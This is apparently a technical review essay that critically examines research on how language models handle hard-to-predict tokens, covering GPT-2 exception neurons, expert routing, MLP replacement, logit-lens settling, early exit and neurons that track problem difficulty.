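In the March data, the exception neuron tends to fire when the next token is easy to predict. It nearly always fires when none of the seven consensus neurons is active, where perplexity is 5.4, and almost never fires when all seven are active, where perplexity is 39.5.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how the neuron's firing relates to the loss. Suppose that at any given consensus level, the average loss is the same whether or not the neuron fires. The mean loss is then about 2.5 nats when it fires and 3.6 nats when it doesn't. If the loss has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the correlation between firing and loss is about −0.12, so firing would be a weak sign that the next token is easy to predict.

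Balogh attributes the low perplexity to the words at those positions, which are often function words such as "a", "the" and "to", and he considers the token after them highly predictable. That is surprising, since many nouns can follow "the". His April finding that the neuron responds to fragments of words fits the low perplexity better, because the rest of a word is often easy to predict, like the "k" after "ar" in the Moses sentence. An indexing error that measured the loss on the function words themselves could also produce low perplexity, because those words are easy to predict, but Balogh describes the correct alignment of activations and losses.

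Stolfo and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion while studying a different question with different text. Neuron 2123's average activation changed substantially in the second copy of their repeated passages, where the next token is easy to predict. Disabling the main induction head in layer 5 then substantially lowered its activation. So the neuron seems to be more active when the model can copy from earlier text, though these results are averages over artificial sequences.

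The April results seem to contradict this. Balogh recorded the probability of the model's top token just before the last MLP. It averaged 0.249 at full consensus and fell steadily to 0.057 at no consensus. He describes neuron 2123 as detecting tokens where the model's prediction is still uncertain.

The two no-consensus groups can't contain the same tokens. The actual next token is never more probable than the top token, so if the top probability averages 0.057, perplexity must be at least 1/0.057, or about 17.5. In March, perplexity at no consensus was only 7.7 with the MLP removed. The MLP's effect also differs. In April, it raised the correct token's average probability at no consensus by 0.187. For that to be a 1.15-fold increase, as in March, the average would have to start at 1.25, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

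The sizes of the groups confirm that they differ:

| Active consensus neurons | Share of tokens, March | Share of tokens, April | Change in mean probability due to the MLP, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.1% | +0.187 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.4% | +0.094 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.5% | +0.045 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 3.1% | +0.030 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 6.2% | +0.014 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 16.7% | −0.004 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 34.0% | −0.014 |
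| 7 | 25.9% | 38.1% | −0.020 |

The firing rule explains this shift well, because a consensus neuron with a slightly negative output can count as silent under the March rule and active under the April rule. On average, 5.2 of the seven neurons were active under the March rule and 5.9 under the April rule, an increase of about 10 percentage points per neuron, the same as for neuron 2 alone. A token where all seven neurons have slightly negative outputs would move from no consensus to full consensus.

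The rule could also explain the reversal in confidence. Any neuron that counts as silent under the April rule also counts as silent under the March rule, so on the same text, April's no-consensus tokens would be a subset of March's, only about 4% of them. That subset could be hard to predict even if the whole group is easy. In April, 27% of the no-consensus tokens were paragraph breaks and rare word fragments. Nobody has shown that this explains the reversal, but Balogh has released code and data for the April paper, so someone could check by computing the loss under both rules.

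The claim of exclusivity also depends on the rule for what counts as firing. When neuron 2123 fires under the April rule, five of the seven consensus neurons fire about as often as usual (0.96 to 1.01 times their usual rate). The opposition between neuron 2123 and the consensus neurons appears only when firing is defined as a clearly positive output.

### Whether the MLP does harm at full consensus

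Balogh argued in April that the last MLP helps when few consensus neurons are active and does harm when five or more are. His evidence is the change the MLP makes to the average probability of the correct token. The change switches from positive to negative between four and five active neurons, and the confidence intervals exclude zero at every level. When all the consensus neurons are active, the MLP lowers the average probability by 0.020.

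But average probability can fall while the loss improves. Suppose the MLP changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.9 and 0.001 to 0.8 and 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, and the mean loss falls from 3.51 to 2.41 nats. Raising the second token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers that token's loss by 2.3 nats but adds almost nothing to the average probability.

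A model can also raise its average probability by being overconfident. Suppose one token follows a certain context 60% of the time and another follows it 40% of the time. A model that predicts these probabilities gives the correct token 0.52 on average, with a mean loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives the first token 99% and the second 1% has a higher average probability, 0.60, but a mean loss of 1.85 nats. A layer that makes predictions more cautious will therefore look harmful by average probability even when it improves them. Some neurons in this MLP, including neuron 2378, make predictions more cautious in this way.

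This happens in the March data. At full consensus, removing the MLP raised perplexity by 10.1%, so on average the MLP lowers the loss there. Balogh reports that on the same tokens, the MLP multiplied the correct token's probability by 0.85. The two results are compatible only if 0.85 is a ratio of average probabilities, because the average of each token's own ratio would be at least 1.10, the factor by which removing the MLP raised perplexity.

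Accuracy also improves. At full consensus in the April data, the MLP moved the correct token into first place in 7,674 cases and out of it in 3,530, a net gain of 5.3 percentage points, which Balogh acknowledges. Of the three measures, only average probability gets worse.

This weakens his suggestion that a model could skip the MLP at full consensus and predict better. He leaves the total effect on perplexity to future work, but based on the March figures, I estimate that zeroing the MLP on the 25.9% of tokens at full consensus would raise overall perplexity by about 2.5%. Tokens with five or more active consensus neurons account for about 61% of the total increase in loss from removing the MLP everywhere, even though the MLP supposedly does harm at these levels. A replacement that takes little compute, such as the average output, might still raise perplexity less than zeroing does.

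### Garden-path sentences and stored facts

Balogh also tested whether neuron 2123 responds to difficult grammar. He used 15 pairs of garden-path sentences, which readers are likely to parse wrongly at first. In "After the dog scratched the vet took off the muzzle", a reader may take "the vet" as the object of "scratched" and have to reparse the sentence on reaching "took". The other sentence in the pair replaces "scratched" with "struggled", which can't take an object.

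Balogh reports that surprisal at the word that settles the structure was higher with verbs like "scratched" in 10 of 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits and a p-value of 0.018. But the values he lists for the individual pairs show higher surprisal in 8 of 15 pairs and a median difference of 0.3 bits. A signed-rank test on those values gives a p-value of about 0.57, so they show no reliable difference.

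Neuron 2123's average activation was nearly the same in the two conditions, 0.102 and 0.105. Balogh concludes that the neuron responds to uncertainty about words but not to syntactic ambiguity. The test is too weak to support this, because the sentences didn't differ reliably in difficulty and with 15 pairs he could detect only a large effect. He also measured the neuron's activation at the word that settles the structure, after the model had read that word. To see whether the neuron anticipates the difficulty, he would need its activation one token earlier.

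In the April paper, Balogh makes a broader claim about "knowledge neurons", the name Dai and colleagues gave in 2022 to neurons that appeared to store facts in BERT, an older language model. He used their method to find the top 20 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP for each of 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's top 20 neurons were among his 27 exception and consensus neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, and many of the same neurons came up for nearly every fact. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average.

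This is reasonable evidence that these particular neurons don't store those facts. It has little bearing on earlier layers, where other researchers have found MLPs that promote correct answers. Balogh also leaves open whether the original finding holds in BERT.

### Other layers and larger models

The two preprints also differ on how unusual the last layer is. In March, Balogh found similar structure in six of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Layer 7, for example, had an exception neuron and one consensus neuron, and layers 8 and 10 each had an exception neuron and three consensus neurons. In April, Balogh described the structure as unique to the last layer, where the highest Jaccard similarity was 0.998, compared with at most 0.384 elsewhere.

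The April comparison used an automatic search for the earlier layers. That search also failed in the last layer, where it missed the Core neurons that Balogh already knew about, so the highest similarity it found there was 0.123. The search therefore can't rule out other such neurons.

Balogh's attempts to replicate the March results in GPT-2 Medium and Large also failed, but they were a poor test because he looked at neuron 2123 and the seven consensus neurons under the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Each model has its own weights, so these are arbitrary neurons in the larger models. In both larger models, about 58% of tokens activated none of the seven, compared with just over 2% in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, he also used the twelfth of 24 layers instead of the last. Balogh acknowledges that finding each model's own exception neuron remains to be done.

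For GPT-2 Large, he did use the last layer, and he describes a mild version of the gradient, but it runs in the opposite direction. The exception neuron in GPT-2 Small fires less as more consensus neurons become active, whereas neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Large fired on 1.6% of tokens when none of the seven consensus neurons was active and on 10.1% when three were.

Balogh has proposed two ideas about larger models. In March, he suggested that sharp switching may result from limited capacity, because an MLP with only 3,072 neurons has to use a compressed solution that wider ones don't need. He proposed testing this on narrower or pruned models. In April, he predicted that deeper models have the same structure in their final MLP, since that is the last chance to adjust the prediction. The existing results for GPT-2 Medium and Large don't favour either idea, because they come from arbitrarily chosen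 neurons.

A proper test would repeat the whole search in the last layer of each model, using the same firing rule throughout. Entropy neurons are good candidates because neuron 2123 is one, and researchers have found others in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. *Context Copying Modulation* uses neurons' weights to identify 12 in the last layer of Phi-1.5.

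## How to tell whether hard tokens are processed differently

In a standard transformer such as GPT-2, every token passes through every attention block and every MLP, however hard the next token is to predict. Taking "a different path" in such a model can only mean that different neurons are active for hard tokens, some blocks contribute more, or the prediction settles at a later layer.

Each of these needs its own measurement and control. Any two tokens activate somewhat different neurons, so a difference between one hard and one easy token is little evidence that difficulty caused it. Some blocks do contribute unequally, as GPT-2 Small's last MLP does at different consensus levels, but those levels don't correspond neatly to difficulty.

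### Models with a real router

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with several smaller ones called experts. A router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and only the highest-scoring experts run (*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, 2025). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B has 32 experts and runs four for each token.

In this design, a hard token can get different experts but not more of them. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) contrasts it with expert-choice routing, where each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it, so some tokens get several experts and others none. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes some routers that adjust the number of experts to an estimate of the input's complexity. Other designs vary the depth. An early-exit model stops at an intermediate layer once the prediction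 looks settled, and a looped model can run its shared layers more times.

A router may sort tokens by type rather than difficulty. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one expert handled 78% of code tokens and 65% of mathematical ones, while another handled 71% of proper nouns. These categories describe the token just read and may have little to do with how hard the next one is to predict.

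Designers can also build difficulty into the router. *MoxE* (2025) has two groups of experts and adds a bias that increasingly favours one group as a token's difficulty d rises. If the router has no other preference between the groups, the odds of choosing the favoured group are e^(2γd), where γ sets the strength of the bias. With γ at 0.5, the odds are even when d is 0 and about 7 to 1 when d is 2. This model sends hard tokens to different experts by design, so its routing isn't evidence that ordinary training produces the same arrangement.

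*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tested how much the router's choice of experts matters in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each token in correct solutions to hard maths problems, the researchers compared the router's choice in the last mixture-of-experts layer with 32 alternative routes that used the same number of experts. They measured difficulty by the probability of the actual next token, averaged over the routes. On easy tokens, every route gave the next token a high probability. On harder ones, the best alternative gave it a much higher probability than the router's choice did.

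However, the researchers could identify the best alternative only after seeing the next token. If 32 routes give that token probabilities scattered at random between 0.3 and 0.5, the best will be close to 0.5, even though no router could have predicted which one it would be. Comparing the router's choice with the average route avoids this problem. The two gave the next token about the same probability at every level of difficulty, so in this layer the router seems to do little better than an arbitrary choice on the tokens where the choice matters.

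### Replacing an MLP with a linear map

Ordinary models have no router, but a researcher can add one afterwards and see which tokens can do without the full computation. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, another single-author preprint, replaced one MLP at a time with the linear map that best reproduced its output:

MLP(x) ≈ W·x + b

He fitted W and b on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the cost at each position on other text:

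extra loss = loss with the linear map − loss with the full MLP

He tested two GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. The table shows how much perplexity rises when the linear map replaces the MLP at every position. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | Layer 8, +1.6% | Layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | Layer 5, +0.38% | Layer 31, +3.7% |
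| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | Layer 5, +8.6% | Layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | Layer 12, +3.1% | Layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | Layer 6, +7.4% | Layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | Layer 10, +1.9% | Layer 0, +513.2% |

Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with the model getting less than 4% worse, but replacing even the best candidates he tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B made those models 8.6% and 7.4% worse. He suspects that Pythia's MLPs are harder to replace because they run in parallel with attention instead of after it. The two families also differ in other ways, including how they encode position. The fit could also be worse in wider models. In Pythia-2.8B, each number in the output depends on 2,560 weights, and 10,000 tokens aren't many for estimating them.

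Balogh then trained a gate to choose between the MLP and the linear map at each position. The simplest gate is a logistic regression on the MLP's input. He labelled positions as suitable for the linear map if their extra loss was at or below the median. The logistic gate identified these positions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.61, and larger gates did no better overall. Yet in the GPT-2 models, the logistic gate sent 25% to 56% of positions to the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

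A weak gate can do this because the linear map adds almost no loss at most positions. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median extra loss was 0.003 nats and the 95th percentile was 0.45. Suppose 94% of positions have no extra loss and the other 6% have 0.4 nats each. Using the linear map everywhere then adds 0.024 nats on average, which raises perplexity by 2.4%. A gate that sends a random 40% of positions to the linear map adds 0.0096 nats, or 1.0%. If the gate sends the positions with extra loss there half as often as the others, perplexity rises by 0.5%.

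A gate that chose positions at random would often come close to Balogh's result. Replacing the MLP at every position in any one of layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, so replacing it at a random 40% of positions should raise perplexity by about 0.6% to 1.0%. Balogh doesn't report the perplexity increase for a random gate, which is the baseline needed to judge how much his gates contribute.

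They seem to contribute something. In four layers of GPT-2 Medium, perplexity with the gate was slightly lower than in the original model, which a random gate would be unlikely to achieve. But the largest improvement was 0.10%, the best result among 23 layers and four types of gate, so some of the improvement may be luck.

Balogh argues that some middle MLPs are harmful. He replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and fine-tuned the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. This lowered perplexity by 10.2% from the original model's, or by 13.5% with further training. Ordinary fine-tuning with the MLPs kept lowered it by 14.8%, so replacing them did slightly worse. Only a version with trained gates, which mixed each MLP with its linear map, beat ordinary fine-tuning. It lowered perplexity by 17.3%, but its perplexity on fiction was 19.7% higher than the original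 model's.

### Which tokens need the nonlinear MLP

Extra loss measures how much worse the prediction gets when the linear map replaces the MLP, so a token can be hard to predict and still have no extra loss. Suppose an unpredictable surname has a loss of 9.0 with either one. Its extra loss would be zero. A repeated name with a loss of 0.1 with the MLP and 2.1 with the linear map would be easy to predict but depend heavily on the MLP. The gate is therefore meant to identify tokens where the nonlinear computation helps, whether they are easy or hard.

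In GPT-2 Medium, the extra loss was almost unrelated to the entropy of the next-token prediction. Balogh tried to predict the extra loss at 50,000 positions from 13 features, including this entropy, the token's frequency and its part of speech. Together, the features explained 0.2% of the variance in layer 1, 1.3% in layer 12 and 0.8% in layer 23. Entropy alone can't explain more than all 13 features do, so its correlation with the extra loss was at most about 0.11.

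This is partly because the extra loss, like the loss itself, depends on which token comes next. Suppose the MLP correctly gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the linear map gives both 0.5. The extra loss is 0.18 nats if the first token comes next and −0.22 if the second does, and averages only 0.02. The KL divergence between the two predictions would be a better target because it doesn't depend on which token comes next.

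Balogh also listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear MLP in layer 12. Each had occurred at least ten times in a sample of Wikipedia text, with an average extra loss above 0.05 nats. He then checked the list on new text:

| New text | Listed tokens found | Still above 0.05 nats | Correlation with the original averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 31.5% | 0.041 |
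| Fiction | 100 | 22.0% | −0.062 |

In the other Wikipedia articles, 26.8% of the listed tokens had a negative average, meaning the linear map predicted better than the MLP for those tokens. Such a list would be no use for deciding when to skip the MLP. But even if tokens do differ in how much they need the MLP, averages of as few as ten noisy values will often change on new text. If the correlations cover only the listed tokens, their 95% ranges are also wide, roughly −0.12 to 0.20 for Wikipedia and −0.26 to 0.14 for fiction.

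Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinear processing depends on the context, not the token. To test this, he subtracted the current token's embedding from the MLP's input and trained one gate on the embedding and another on the remainder. In layer 23, the embedding gate had an AUROC of 0.567, the remainder gate 0.605, and a gate with the full input 0.609. In layer 12, however, the embedding gate had an AUROC of 0.568 and the full-input gate 0.579.

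The same comparison includes a gate labelled "token type", which Balogh doesn't explain. It scored 0.579 in layer 12 and 0.607 in layer 23, almost the same as the full gate. The subtraction also may not remove the token's identity, because earlier layers can write information about the token into the residual stream in other directions. The failed lists are good evidence against fixed rules for each token, but the gates don't show that the token is irrelevant.

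### The layer at which a prediction settles

Another way to look for different processing is to follow the prediction through the layers. In 2020, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. This method, called the logit lens, gives a provisional prediction at every layer.

Early layers may store information in a form that the unembedding can't read. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the current token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens adds a learned linear correction for each layer, replacing the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ with A_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ before the final normalisation. They trained this correction to match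 the model's final prediction. Using the tuned lens, they found that predictions tended to settle in later layers for examples that the model needed many training steps to learn. This was early evidence of a link between difficulty and depth, although it measured difficulty by how long examples took to learn, not by the loss on each token.

Studies differ in when they count a prediction as settled. Suppose the leading candidates after layers 1 to 6 are "the", "moon", "the", "sun", "moon" and "moon". The final choice, "moon", first leads after layer 2 but leads without interruption only from layer 5. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, mainly recorded the first layer at which the final choice led. They used the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

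In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top candidate at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. This does not necessarily mean that easy tokens settle early, because the early layers favour common words regardless of the context. After Pythia-6.9B's first layer, the top candidate was one of the ten most frequent tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for the final prediction. About 80% of those early guesses later changed.

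If the first layer always predicts "the", the model will seem to have decided immediately at every position where its final prediction is "the", even where the choice was difficult. Gupta and colleagues got similar results when they recorded the last time that the final prediction became the top-ranked token, but that doesn't fully solve the problem, because a default prediction can stay top-ranked through every layer. Training a tuned lens with far less weight on the most frequent token didn't remove the preference for common words, so that preference probably isn't an artefact of the lens. A fair comparison of easy and hard tokens still has to match them on frequency.

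Multi-token answers are a better test, because later tokens are usually easier once the model has the first. Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B on three-token answers such as "New York City" and included only tokens that the model got right. On average, the correct first token was the top prediction from around layer 27, the second from layer 20 and the third from layer 12. However, they used 409 prompts for first tokens and 924 for third tokens, so the averages don't come from the same set of facts, and they didn't sort the tokens by loss.

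Uncertain predictions can also settle late because the top candidates have similar logits. Suppose four layers remain and each can change the logit gap between the top two candidates by at most 0.5. A lead of 5 can't be reversed, but a lead of 0.3 could reverse several times. The two tokens could therefore settle at different layers even if the remaining layers did the same amount of processing on both. Measuring how far each layer moves the whole prediction would help to distinguish extra processing from a small logit gap. The definition of hard tokens in the looped-model study has a related problem.

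### Late settling in newer models

In the preprint *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) used the stricter definition, under which a token settles at the earliest layer after which the leading candidate no longer changes. Hu applied the logit lens to text that six open models generated from nine prompts. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers.

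Hu doesn't compare tokens with different losses, so these figures compare models rather than easy and hard tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has the fewest late-settling tokens, but in one run it fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens among 2,048. Loops are easy to predict, which might explain some of the early settling. Llama-3.1-8B is also the only one of the six models without further training after pretraining. That might explain the early settling too, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The logit lens can also decode earlier layers inaccurately, which makes tokens appear to settle late.

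Early exit offers a practical check, because it saves time only if many tokens don't need the last layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, gave models an unrealistic advantage by letting them compare each layer's output with the final one before deciding whether to stop. They then looked for the largest share of layers that a model could skip while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy:

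| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU (general knowledge) | Layers skipped on GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Even skipping 7.26% of gpt-oss-20B's 24 layers removes less than two layers per token. Wei and colleagues applied the output matrix directly to the intermediate layers, so a trained correction like the tuned lens might allow earlier exits. Without one, few tokens in newer models seem to be finished well before the last layer.

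gpt-oss-20B settles latest in Hu's study but can skip the most layers here, probably because the two studies measure different things. Wei and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B's logits as a whole resembled the final ones from early on, while the ranking of the top ten candidates kept changing. The logits can be similar across the whole vocabulary even when the two leading tokens are still changing places. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) compares the full probability distributions and labels tokens "deep-thinking" if their distribution approaches the final one only in late layers. Anyone claiming that hard tokens settle later therefore has to specify whether they mean the leading token, the probabilities or the logits.

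Wei and colleagues also measured how similar the residual stream at each layer was to the residual stream at the final layer. In almost all the models they tested, this similarity varied little between tokens, which suggests that a model processes most tokens in broadly the same way from layer to layer. But the measure covers the whole vector, and a small change in the vector can change the prediction.

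### Using surprise to choose neurons

If hard tokens need more neurons, a model could save time by computing fewer on easy ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, tried this with a method called CLADA, which needs no retraining. In each MLP, it skips neurons whose output vectors, multiplied by their activations, are shorter than a threshold. The researchers set a base threshold for each layer so that the combined output of the skipped neurons is on average at most 20% as long as the MLP's full output. CLADA then adjusts it during generation:

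threshold = base · (1 + λ·S + γ·E)

S is 1 if surprisal is above its median for the text so far and 0 otherwise, and E is the same for entropy. CLADA has to choose the neurons before computing the next prediction, so both signals measure how difficult the last token was, not the next one.

The paper is unclear about whether CLADA uses more or fewer neurons after a difficult token. It gives λ as 0.80 and γ as 0.12. With these values, the threshold rises to 1.92 times the base when both signals are high, so CLADA skips more neurons, the opposite of the stated aim. But in the regression the values came from, they are −0.80 and −0.12. With the minus signs, the threshold falls to 0.08 times the base, and nearly all neurons stay active.

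That regression is also weak evidence that hard tokens need more neurons. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of one text with the beginning of another and measured how much more alike the neurons' activations became in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B. The activations became less alike when surprisal and entropy were higher. Similarity between activations doesn't measure how many neurons either text needs, so there is no obvious reason to adjust a threshold by the regression's coefficients.

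CLADA does make generation faster. Llama 3 8B took 64.0 seconds to generate 1,024 tokens, down from 81.3, while skipping about half of its MLP neurons. To see what surprisal and entropy contributed, the researchers removed both signals and kept the base threshold:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Time | Score kept on HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both signals | 64.0 s | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
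| Without them | 62.8 s | 97.1% | 97.7% | 96.5% | 98.3% |

The speed comes from skipping neurons in general, since the model was slightly faster without the signals. With both signals, the model kept another 1.2 to 2.5 points of its original score. However, using only one was apparently worse than using neither. On XSum, a summarisation task, the model kept 93.9% of its original score with surprisal alone and 92.4% with entropy alone. This is hard to explain if each signal identifies tokens that need more neurons, unless the two versions differed in some other way.

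Even the gain from using both signals could arise because they lower the threshold, if they do, and so activate more neurons on average. The extra neurons could improve the scores regardless of which tokens use them. A better control would shuffle the threshold adjustments among the tokens of each text, keeping the adjustments the same but changing where they apply. If the scores stayed the same, the gain would not have come from matching the neurons to difficult tokens.

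## How token difficulty relates to the difficulty of a whole problem

A language model can get a hard problem wrong even when the text is easy for it to predict. Per-token loss measures how well the model predicted each next token, while a problem is hard if the model is unlikely to reach the right answer. Loss can even be lower on harder problems, so a neuron that tracks loss doesn't necessarily track how hard a problem is.

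### Why answers to hard problems can be predictable

Most tokens in a solution are easy to predict from the ones before them, such as those that copy an equation or complete a word. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and only three of them determine the method. If the loss on each of those three rises from 1 to 3 nats, the mean loss over the answer rises by only 0.03 nats. A wrong choice of method can still make the answer wrong, even if the text that follows is fluent.

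A longer solution can also give a hard problem a higher total loss than an easy one, even when its mean loss per token is lower. For example, if the solution to an easy problem has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5 nats, its total loss is 50 nats. If the solution to a hard problem has 400 tokens with a mean loss of 0.3 nats, its total loss is 120 nats.

Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, found this pattern in MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded from level 1 (easy) to level 5 (hard). They ran the model MiMo-7B on the solutions that come with the problems. Mean loss per token correlated with level at −0.249, so the tokens in solutions to harder problems tended to be easier to predict. Total loss rose with level because solutions to harder problems were longer. In solutions the model wrote itself, the correlation between mean loss and level was −0.158.

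Length may also explain part of the negative correlation, since later tokens have more context and tend to be easier to predict. The pattern was still there, though less clear, when the researchers compared tokens at the same relative position in the model's own answers. But this comparison doesn't fully control for context, because the midpoint of a long answer has more text before it than the midpoint of a short one.

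### What a shallow predictor misses

Herrmann and colleagues wanted to measure how much computation a prediction takes, regardless of its loss. Some models come with a small extra module, often a single transformer block, that uses little compute to predict the next token. It receives the main model's final residual stream from the previous position and the embedding of the current token, but not the main model's output at the current position. Their measure, multiple token divergence, is the KL divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the full model's prediction and q is the module's. Suppose the full model gives two digits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the module gives both 0.5. The divergence is 0.37 nats, although the loss is only 0.11 if the likelier digit follows. If the model and the module each give both digits 0.5, the divergence is zero and the loss is 0.69. The divergence is high where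 the deeper layers change the prediction, even if the token is easy for the full model.

The researchers trained small models on artificial sequences to test the measure. Random tokens are impossible to predict well, but their divergence was low because no amount of computation helps. The divergence was high only when the model had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language from the sequence.

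On the written MATH solutions, the divergence correlated with the level at 0.179, or 0.162 after controlling for the loss. Both correlations are small, since 0.179 accounts for about 3% of the variation. Mistral 7B has no such module, so the researchers trained modules of one to three blocks for it. The relationship was weaker in this model, with correlations after controlling for the loss of 0.09 to 0.11 on written solutions and 0.04 to 0.05 on the model's own. Herrmann and colleagues warn that a high divergence may come from a simple pattern that is beyond the module's capacity.

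### Neurons that respond to a problem's level

Sampling many answers and taking a majority vote usually improves accuracy, but it wastes computation on problems that the model would have solved in one attempt. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, used neurons to decide how many answers to sample. They ran each MATH problem through a model once and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the problem. For a threshold level θ, they calculated

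gap(θ) = mean activation on problems up to level θ − mean activation on problems above θ

They kept the neurons with a positive gap at either of two thresholds and called them difficulty-sensitive neurons. They then trained a linear probe on these neurons to separate easy problems from hard ones, leaving out the levels in between. If the probe's score for a new problem was below the average for its dataset, the model gave a single answer. Otherwise, it sampled more answers until one answer made up more than half of the samples.

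On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 6.7 answers per problem and reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a vote over 40 answers. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, it used an average of 26.2 answers per problem and solved one problem fewer than the 40-answer vote.

These savings are weak evidence about the neurons, because the stopping rule was also looser than in the adaptive methods used for comparison, which stopped only at 95% agreement or after five identical answers. Applying the looser rule to every problem would show how much the probe contributes. The probe's scores are better evidence, because they rose steadily from level 1 to level 5 and were higher still for AIME problems, which weren't in the training data.

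Yoon and colleagues describe the selected neurons as highly sparse but don't say how many there are. If activations were unrelated to difficulty, about half of all neurons would still have a positive gap at each threshold by chance. As printed, the rule also selects only neurons that are more active on easier problems. Without a comparison with random neurons or the whole layer, the experiment shows that the selected neurons contain information about difficulty, but not that the information is concentrated in them.

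### Neurons in correct and incorrect answers

*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* counted how many different neurons were active at any point while Qwen3-4B-Think wrote each of its 64 answers to a problem. Correct answers activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones. The difference also appeared when answers were compared after the same number of tokens, so it wasn't only due to length.

At each token, a neuron counts as active if its direct contribution to that token's score is among the 500 largest in the model, so every token has about the same number of active neurons. Two tokens with the same 500 active neurons give a total of 500, and two with none in common give 1,000. The finding is therefore that correct answers reuse the same neurons more, not that each token has fewer active neurons.

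Harder problems have more incorrect answers, so a comparison across problems could reflect the problems as much as the answers. The researchers also used neurons to choose among the 64 answers to the same problem, which avoids this. They picked either the answer with the fewest active neurons or the one whose active neurons overlapped most with those of its closest neighbours among the other answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Think:

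| Benchmark | Average answer | Majority vote | Fewest neurons | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (maths) | 74.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 66.3 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 96.0 | – | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 61.9 | – | 58.1 | 61.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 84.6 | – | 83.8 | 86.0 |

Choosing the answer with the fewest neurons came within one problem of majority voting on the 60 AIME problems. On all three code benchmarks, it did worse than picking an answer at random, so a low count isn't a general sign of a correct answer. The researchers suggest that the method does poorly on code because code has many valid solutions and draws on a wider range of knowledge.

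### Fifty neurons against the whole layer

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a small set of neurons with the whole layer. The study used 1,040 questions about planning problems, such as which actions are possible now or whether a fact can ever become true. It estimated two difficulty scores for each question from many models' right and wrong answers. One score reflects how hard it is to check actions and their immediate effects, and the other reflects how hard it is to reason about all the states that a plan could reach.

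They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from layer 52 of Qwen3.5-27B and tested them on types of question the probes hadn't seen. For the difficulty of checking actions, the mean squared error was 1.53 with the 50 neurons most strongly correlated with the score and 1.25 with the whole layer. For the difficulty of reasoning about reachable states, the errors were 4.75 and 4.18, respectively. The "neurons" appear to be the 5,120 coordinates of the MLP's output, not its hidden units. Of these, 4,960 counted as selective for one score or the other.

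So the 50 neurons contain a good deal of the layer's information about difficulty, but not all of it. Averaged over both scores, their error was 3.14, compared with 2.72 for the whole layer and 4.00 for a baseline that knew only the type of question. The 50 neurons therefore achieved about two-thirds of the whole layer's improvement over that baseline.

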